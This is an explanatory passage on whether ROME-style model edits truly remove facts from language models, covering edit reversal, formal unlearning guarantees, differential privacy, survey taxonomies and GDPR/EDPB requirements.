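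Xie and colleagues traced the effect by copying hidden states from a run with the extra text into a run without it. Copying the state at the subject's last token in the early layers made the new answer less probable. Copying the state at the end of the prompt in the later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one. Some later attention layers raised the old answer's probability, while the MLP layers lowered it.

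This can be reconciled with Holmov and colleagues' finding that later attention carries the new answer, if attention simply delivers whatever information is available. The edited layer's signal dominates when there is no extra text. Adding the text weakens the signal at the subject, as we might expect if the earlier words shift the subject's key away from the one ROME edited, and attention can bring in the old answer from elsewhere. It is still unclear whether that answer comes from the model's weights or from the words just before the question.

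### Undoing an edit without the original weights

Reversing an edit is informative when a person has only the edited model, because any fact they recover must still have been in that model.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents a method for reversing edits that removes the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit's column $\Lambda$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces, so the method had to remove more of them.

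The 2×2 example shows what this does. The edited matrix returned $(1,3)$ for $k_*$, where the original had returned $(1,1)$. Dropping the larger of its two pieces leaves approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.97 & -0.17\\ -0.07 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix returns about $(0.8, -0.1)$ for $k_*$. It no longer contains the edit, but it has also lost everything the original matrix did in the second output dimension. Dropping a piece removes the old content along with the new and can't recreate what the edit overwrote.

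A large matrix has many more dimensions, so losing one does much less damage. In GPT2-XL, dropping the largest piece brought back the original next token for 87% of the edits. In those cases, the model could evidently give its old answer without whatever the edit had overwritten, which is strong, direct evidence that the edit masked the fact.

The argument is weaker for newer models. When 15 pieces were dropped in Qwen2.5, a quarter of the next tokens were still the edited answer, and about an eighth matched neither the edited answer nor the original model's output, so removing an edit doesn't always restore the old output.

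Other editing methods leave less distinct traces in the weights. Reversing AlphaEdit required removing 475 pieces in GPT2-XL, which restored 81% of the original next tokens, and 2,162 pieces in Llama 3, which restored 64%.

The same paper shows that the new answer can also be read from the weights. The researchers fed the model five meaningless tokens and trained one of its layers so that the model would output the new answer when they inserted an edited matrix. After training on 600 ROME edits, the model gave the new answer for other edits with 91% to 99% accuracy. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was below 3%. The researchers made the training edits on the original model, and anyone who still has that model can compare the two versions directly. The result is therefore more useful as evidence of how prominent a ROME edit is than as a practical tool.

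Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reverse some edits and leave others in place. They need the edited weights and a list of the subjects and relations to reverse, but not the original model. They also start with the largest pieces, but shrink individual entries instead of dropping whole pieces:

$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + (U \odot G_u)\,\Sigma\,(V \odot G_v)^T$$

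$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the largest pieces, $W_{\text{res}}$ is the rest of the matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $G_u$ and $G_v$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that training adjusts, and the method rescales each shrunken column to its original length. For the chosen facts, the training target is the output of a model with the largest pieces removed entirely.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits from CounterFact and reversed 50. They measured how often the next token matched the original model's on reworded prompts about the reversed facts. This rose from 21% to 96% for GPT-2 XL, from 31% to 84% for Mistral-7B and from 28% to 76% for Llama-3-8B. For the 50 edits they wanted to keep, the next token matched the edited model's in 74%, 90% and 84% of cases, respectively.

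The selective step helps repair a model, but it adds little for someone who only wants to read a deleted answer. That person could drop the largest pieces and query the resulting model, which in this test matched the original about as often as it did with the selective step.

| Method | What it needs besides the edited weights | What it recovers | Success on ROME edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mask (Holmov and colleagues) | The original model and thousands of other edits, for training | A preference for the old answer over the new | 68–82% |
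| Dropping the largest pieces (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*) | Nothing | The original next token | 63–94% |
| Reading the edit (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*) | Hundreds of other edits, for training | The new answer | 91–99% |
| Selective shrinking (Jiang and colleagues) | A list of the facts to reverse | The original next token for those facts | 76–96% |

None of these rates shows whether a model has forgotten a fact, because these studies, too, lack a control model that never learned it.

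Jiang and colleagues also found that an edit may block little more than the start of the old answer. They gave ROME-edited models the first token that the original model would have produced and let them continue. Between 39% and 55% of the following tokens matched the original model's output. Some of that agreement comes from ordinary grammar, but a similar match for a deleted address would suggest that part of it could still be recovered.

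### Would a refusal be as easy to undo?

These reversal experiments all replaced one answer with another, and there is less evidence about forgetting. Xie and colleagues report that models which fail to forget after unlearning show a similar pattern in their attention heads, and Boglioni and colleagues tested AlphaEdit as an unlearning method. Neither result concerns ROME with a refusal as its target.

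The algebra gives no reason to expect refusals to be safer, since a refusal overwrites the matrix along only one direction too. With several deletions, a shared refusal could even make reversal easier. Suppose the columns of all the edits pointed in exactly the same direction, so that $\Lambda_i = c_i\Lambda$. Their sum would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Lambda\, r_i^T = \Lambda\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i r_i\right)^T$$

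This is a single rank-one matrix no matter how many facts the editor deleted, so dropping one large piece might bring them all back. Real edits would only approximate this, because each column also depends on what the layer previously returned for that subject. But edits with many different new answers don't combine into one large piece. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits to GPT-J, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* had to drop 105 pieces to get its best result, 59%.

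The edit's row could still identify the person who asked to be forgotten, even though the new answer, "dummy", would be harmless if read from the weights. Someone who isolated the row and had an estimate of $C$ could multiply the two to get the subject's key, then compare it with the keys for a list of names.

The main evidence that refusals might behave differently comes from Patil and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, where "dummy" edits had an advantage over false answers. That advantage almost vanished on Llama-2-7B. Their maximum-entropy edits are the most likely exception, because they don't promote any one token and may not leave such a prominent piece to remove. Dropping the largest pieces takes no training, so researchers could easily try it on a model edited with each of these targets, and on a TOFU model retrained without the deleted authors as a control.

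## Why is editing classed as suppression and not as formal removal?

A ROME edit would not count as formal removal even if nobody managed to undo it, because formal removal requires a proof about the procedure that changed the model. A failed attack shows only that that one attack failed. The survey by Shankar and colleagues lists ROME as behavioural suppression and as having no formal guarantee. These are separate judgements, and the second is easier to check.

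### What a formal guarantee means

Training involves chance. A model starts from random weights and processes its texts in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare the probabilities of ending up with particular models. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Exact unlearning requires

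$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T]$$

for every set of models $T$. The left side is the probability that training on all the data and then unlearning $F$ produces a model in $T$. The right side is the probability that training without $F$ does so. $T$ could contain all models that give "Seattle" a probability above 50% after "the city of", or all models from which a certain attack recovers a phone number.

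Retraining meets this condition by definition. A method called SISA meets it with less computation by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Shankar and colleagues consider even SISA too computationally demanding for large language models.

A looser definition allows the two probabilities to differ a little. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* was among the first papers to propose one, in 2019, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives a common version:

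$$e^{-\varepsilon}\left(\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T] - \delta\right) \le \Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

If $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$, and 10% of retraining runs would produce a model that lists a certain phone number among 20 candidates, then the chance that an unlearned model does the same must be between 3.7% and 27.2%, because the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. If retraining could never produce such a model, unlearning couldn't either.

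We can also work out how well anyone could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Let $a$ be the rate at which a tester mistakes retrained models for unlearned ones, and $b$ the rate of the opposite mistake. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives the limit

$$|1 - a - b| \le 1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the right side is 0.46. If a coin toss decides which model the tester receives, the tester can identify it correctly at most 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 52.5%, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is 99.995%, which barely constrains the tester.

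The guarantee holds for every set $T$, so unlike experiments, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore defines an unlearning algorithm as an update together with a certificate, and considers empirical results insufficient on their own because many uses of unlearning involve private data.

### Why the definition does not fit ROME

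The unlearning algorithm in these formulas takes the model, the training data and the forget set as input. ROME takes the model, a fact triple, an edit target and some statistics from Wikipedia text. Without a forget set, $D \setminus F$ is undefined, so there is no specific retrained model to compare with the edited one.

Someone could supply a forget set after the edit, such as every text that says the Space Needle is in Seattle. But they would have to decide whether to include a photo caption about the Seattle skyline or a tourist's account of a day that began at the Space Needle and ended at Pike Place Market. Each choice leads to a different retrained model, while ROME would make the same edit whichever texts they included.

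TOFU avoids this problem because its forget set is a known list of questions about invented authors. Even there, the usual edit targets conflict with the definition. Let $T$ be the set of models that answer most questions about the forgotten authors by repeating "dummy", as Hossain and Kagal's edited model did. An edited model is almost certain to be in $T$, while a retrained model almost never is. Even if one retraining run in a million produced such a model, the inequality with $\delta = 0$ would require $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least about a million, and so $\varepsilon$ to be at least about 13.8. An edit like this therefore violates any guarantee strong enough to be useful. Editing a model to refuse has the same problem if retrained models would normally invent an answer, as the one in Hossain and Kagal's comparison seems to have done.

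An editor could try to choose a target that imitates a retrained model, but would first have to know what that model would output. The rest of the weights would still come from training on the forget set, and a proof of formal removal would have to show that this makes almost no difference.

ROME's mathematics can't supply that proof because its least-squares problem keeps one layer's outputs close to those of the original model, which learned the fact. AlphaEdit's theoretical guarantee is also about keeping other knowledge unchanged. Both are reasons to expect limited damage, but neither establishes how close the edited model is to one that never saw the data.

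### Guarantees that begin with private training

The main way to get a bound for a large model is to limit, from the start, how much it can learn from any one record. Differential privacy does this. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D') \in T]$$

for every set $T$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. This looks like the unlearning guarantee without an unlearning algorithm. If the model barely depends on a record, the developer can leave it unchanged after a deletion request and still satisfy the bound. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* describes private training and full retraining as the two ends of a spectrum, with other removal methods in between. It also shows the price of the private end, since models trained this way lose significant accuracy even when $\varepsilon$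 is large.

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\sum_j g_j \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g_j\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_j$ for the gradient from training example $j$. If a gradient is longer than $c$, DP-SGD shortens it to $c$, so no single example can push the weights very far. The random noise then hides most of what each example contributed. A rigorous treatment also needs a small $\delta$, because the noise is occasionally too weak to hide an example.

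Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, try to recover the lost accuracy. Their procedure has three stages:

1. The developer trains a base model with differential privacy and keeps it.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy on the original data, without privacy protection, and releases it.
3. After a deletion request, the developer discards the released model, returns to the base model and fine-tunes it on the retain set.

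The deleted text can affect the final model only through the private base model. Later processing cannot weaken differential privacy, so the base model's bound also applies to the final model. A ROME edit to a privately trained model would likewise preserve its guarantee, but that guarantee would come entirely from the training.

For the first stage, Al Mahmud and colleagues used either DP-SGD or a method that replaces revealing noun phrases in the training texts. The chance of replacing a word $w$ with $w'$ is proportional to $e^{\varepsilon u(w, w')}$, where $u$ measures how similar the words are. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the choice more random, which hides more but also teaches the model more nonsense.

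Each deletion took half as many passes through the data as training from scratch, five instead of ten for Phi-1.5B and three instead of six for Llama-2-7B. This is a large saving, but half of a modern model's training still takes a great deal of compute, while a ROME edit takes seconds. DP-SGD required too much compute for the researchers to run on Llama-2-7B. They also started from models that other companies had already trained without differential privacy and applied it only to TOFU, so the guarantee covers the invented authors but nothing the models had learned before.

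Al Mahmud and colleagues cite the inventors of differential privacy as saying that $\varepsilon$ should be at most 1 and that values above 10 protect too little. But the definition covers datasets that differ in one record. If they differ in $k$ records, we apply the inequality $k$ times, which gives $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Their experiments removed 200 of TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs. If $\varepsilon$ refers to one pair, even their strictest setting, 0.5, gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 100 for the whole request. With word replacement, the total also grows with every phrase replaced in a text.

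Differential privacy suits a home address that appears on one web page much better than a fact that appears on many. If 1,000 pages mention where the Space Needle is, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per page adds up to 100 for all of them, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

Shankar and colleagues add that a developer can't apply differential privacy to a model already trained without it. Their survey includes exceptions to their claim that differential privacy is the only family of methods with mathematically verifiable guarantees, such as SISA and Forgetting-MarI. They describe Forgetting-MarI, a fine-tuning method that targets only what the forget set adds to the retain set, as having a provable bound on the remaining influence. ROME's lack of a guarantee is common among the non-gradient approaches in their table, where seven of the nine methods have none.

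### The three levels of forgetting

To classify methods, Shankar and colleagues use three levels, which they also treat as a scale of resistance to attackers.

| Level | What changes in the model | Protection, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | It stops giving the forgotten answers to ordinary prompts | Holds against people who send ordinary prompts |
| Representation-level attenuation | The information in its hidden states becomes weaker | Makes recovery harder for people who know the architecture or know that unlearning took place |
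| True forgetting | It becomes equivalent to a retrained model | Holds against everyone, including people with the weights |

ROME is classed as suppression, the lowest level, for two reasons. Causal tracing finds the place where a fact is most prominent, but not every place that contributes to it. Patil and colleagues also recovered supposedly deleted answers from models edited with ROME and MEMIT.

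The causal tracing argument explains why ROME should fall short of true forgetting, but it doesn't rule out attenuation. By the survey's definition, attenuation only has to weaken the information and may leave some of it recoverable. In Patil and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, "dummy" edits cut extraction from the hidden states by roughly 60%, which could well count as weakening.

Alternatively, the edit may add such a strong signal for "dummy" that the old answer drops off the list of candidates without becoming any weaker. The shared-mask and reversal experiments support this explanation for edits that replace one answer with another. Suppression is therefore a well-supported label for ordinary ROME edits and a plausible one for deletions. The maximum-entropy edits are the best candidates for a higher level because they act directly on the intermediate layers.

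The top level combines two requirements, and a model can meet one without the other. A model that has truly forgotten should be equivalent to a retrained one, and it should contain no information attributable to the removed data. Shankar and colleagues conclude that such a model is safe even against people who have the weights, because the knowledge no longer exists in it. This follows only if the model can't learn or infer the knowledge from the retain set. A model retrained without one travel publisher's articles would meet the first requirement and still know where the Space Needle is.

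The survey also specifies which level each kind of threat requires. Suppression is enough for copyrighted text, but personal details require attenuation, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. By this standard ROME isn't adequate for removing a home address, because it is classed as suppression.

The sources also use the word "approximate" inconsistently. Shankar and colleagues put model editing under approximate unlearning, which they define by the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound, although their table lists ROME as having no such bound. Al Mahmud and colleagues use the word more loosely, for methods that rely on experiments and have no guarantee, and ROME is approximate only in this sense.

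### Sorting methods by what they are meant to do

*SoK*, a 2025 survey by Ren and colleagues, sorts unlearning methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge inside the model, while suppression-intended methods are meant to keep it out of the outputs, though it may remain in the model. It lists "model editing" under removal, which might seem to contradict Shankar and colleagues.

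However, the survey uses the term for task arithmetic, which works very differently from ROME. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten and records how the weights change. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the original weights should then push the model away from the material:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

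Task arithmetic tries to reverse learning, whereas ROME edits the model to produce a new response. The closest counterparts to ROME's deletion targets are mostly classed as formal removal.

| What the ROME edit aims for | Most similar category in *SoK* | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| "dummy" or a refusal | Training the model to refuse | Suppression |
| A false answer | Training on incorrect labels | Suppression |
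| A low probability for the old answer (fact erasure) | Gradient ascent | Removal |
| Maximum entropy at intermediate layers | Redirecting hidden states | Suppression |

Classifying edits by purpose would change the answer again, but we can't tell from purpose what happened to the fact, because two people could make exactly the same change to a matrix for different purposes. Patil and colleagues wanted to delete information from the weights, so by purpose their "dummy" edits would count as removal. Meng and colleagues wanted to update facts, which is neither removal nor suppression.

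The classification is also a poor predictor of how well a method prevents recovery. In Patil and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, maximum-entropy edits, which resemble a suppression method, leaked the least information from the hidden states. *SoK* cites research in which task arithmetic, a removal method, left a greater risk of recovery than gradient ascent.

Ren and colleagues themselves doubt that methods intended to remove knowledge remove much of it. They describe an experiment on TOFU that compared a model's hidden states for questions it should forget, questions it should retain, and questions it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the first group, its hidden states for them should have resembled those for the unseen questions. After gradient ascent, the hidden states for the retained and unseen questions stayed close together, while those for the questions it should forget formed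 a distant cluster, so the model had learned to detect these questions and respond to them differently.

ROME probably produces the same pattern, since its update depends on matching the subject's key. If the model answers "dummy" only when asked about certain people, anyone who tries enough names can find out who asked to be forgotten. Running the three-group comparison on a TOFU model edited with ROME would test this.

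### Is a retrained model the right standard for a fact?

Patil and colleagues note that "deleting" is poorly defined for language models. They judge a deletion by whether someone can still get the old answer onto a short list of candidates, rather than by whether the model resembles a retrained one.

This standard has two advantages for facts. It requires no forget set, so it applies directly to a fact triple. It also catches leaks that the formal definition permits, since a method that matched retraining perfectly would still leak any phone number that a retrained model can infer.

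A test covers only the attacks that someone tries, while the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition covers every possible attack but requires only that the result be about as good as retraining. A stronger standard for facts could combine the two by requiring that no attack on the model succeed more often than guessing without the model. Meeting that standard would take a proof about all attacks, which extraction experiments don't provide.

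The choice of standard makes little difference for ROME, because it lacks the bound that the formal definition requires and fails Patil and colleagues' test on the models they tried. The choice matters more for methods that would meet one standard and fail the other. Retraining, for example, would meet the formal definition but fail Patil and colleagues' test if the model could still infer the answer.

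### Why the weights alone cannot prove removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights can't settle a developer's claim that it has forgotten someone's data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

A training step typically averages the gradients from a small batch of examples. In a model with a single weight, a batch of three examples that push the weight by 2, 4 and 6 has an average of 4. A batch that pushes it by 1, 5 and 6 has the same average, so it changes the weight in the same way. If the deleted record was in the first batch, the developer can claim to have used the second.

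Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that such substitutes exist for this kind of training under certain assumptions about the data, and find them in experiments with standard models and datasets. The substitutes don't have to match exactly, because small numerical differences between computers already keep training steps from being perfectly reproducible. A dishonest developer could therefore take a genuine training log, replace every batch that contains the record, and claim that the unchanged model was never trained on it.

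This undermines definitions that count a model as unlearned if its weights are close to those of some retrained model, since a developer might satisfy them by doing nothing. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee is less vulnerable to this problem because it describes the whole procedure, not one set of weights. But Thudi and colleagues point out that someone still has to verify that the developer used the certified procedure. They conclude that a credible claim of unlearning requires both a procedure that ensures removal and evidence that outsiders can inspect to confirm the developer carried it out correctly.

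ROME could provide good evidence that the developer made the edit. An auditor with the old and new weights could subtract one from the other, check that a single matrix had changed by a rank-one update, and recompute the key from the subject's name. These checks would not show removal, however, because nothing in the procedure ensures it.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, since nobody has that model to compare with. It proposes a test of statistical independence instead, and proves that passing this test while preserving the model's usefulness implies approximate unlearning. This guarantee is easier to check, but it still concerns the influence of data, so it still requires a forget set, which ROME lacks.

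### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to have their personal data erased. As *SoK* summarises it, the right applies when the data are no longer necessary, when someone has processed them unlawfully or when the person withdraws consent. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to inform others who are processing them. A developer that has published a model's weights might therefore have to tell the people who downloaded them about an erasure request, even though it can't edit their copies.

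How this applies to a model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of EU countries, said in its opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) that authorities should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, both the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" when they assess this.

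These conditions are much closer to Patil and colleagues' standard than to the formal definition. They concern what someone can extract from the model, and the opinion explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, which fits a list of candidate answers better than a single answer. If the weights are public, reading the hidden states is presumably a method someone is reasonably likely to use. An extraction rate of about a third would be hard to call insignificant.

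The influence of training data still matters to some extent. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, a legal commentary, lists membership inference among the attacks to consider. Such an attack is used to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and a small $\varepsilon$ makes that difficult. A formal guarantee could therefore be strong evidence for a developer.

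It is less clear that a developer needs a formal guarantee. Al Mahmud and colleagues claim that methods without formal guarantees fail to meet the right to be forgotten, and Shankar and colleagues repeat the claim. But Al Mahmud and colleagues also argue that the GDPR doesn't require complete removal, because anonymizing the data is enough. The EDPB's conditions refer to likelihoods, not mathematical proof. The EDPB's opinion of 17 December 2024 calls for a thorough, documented evaluation of the risk of identification, according to *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Good enough attack tests might satisfy that requirement.

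A ROME edit could contribute to the anonymity test only in a limited way, because the test covers everyone whose data went into the model, while an edit changes one fact about one person. Even completely removing one person's address would not change the model's status if it still revealed other people's.
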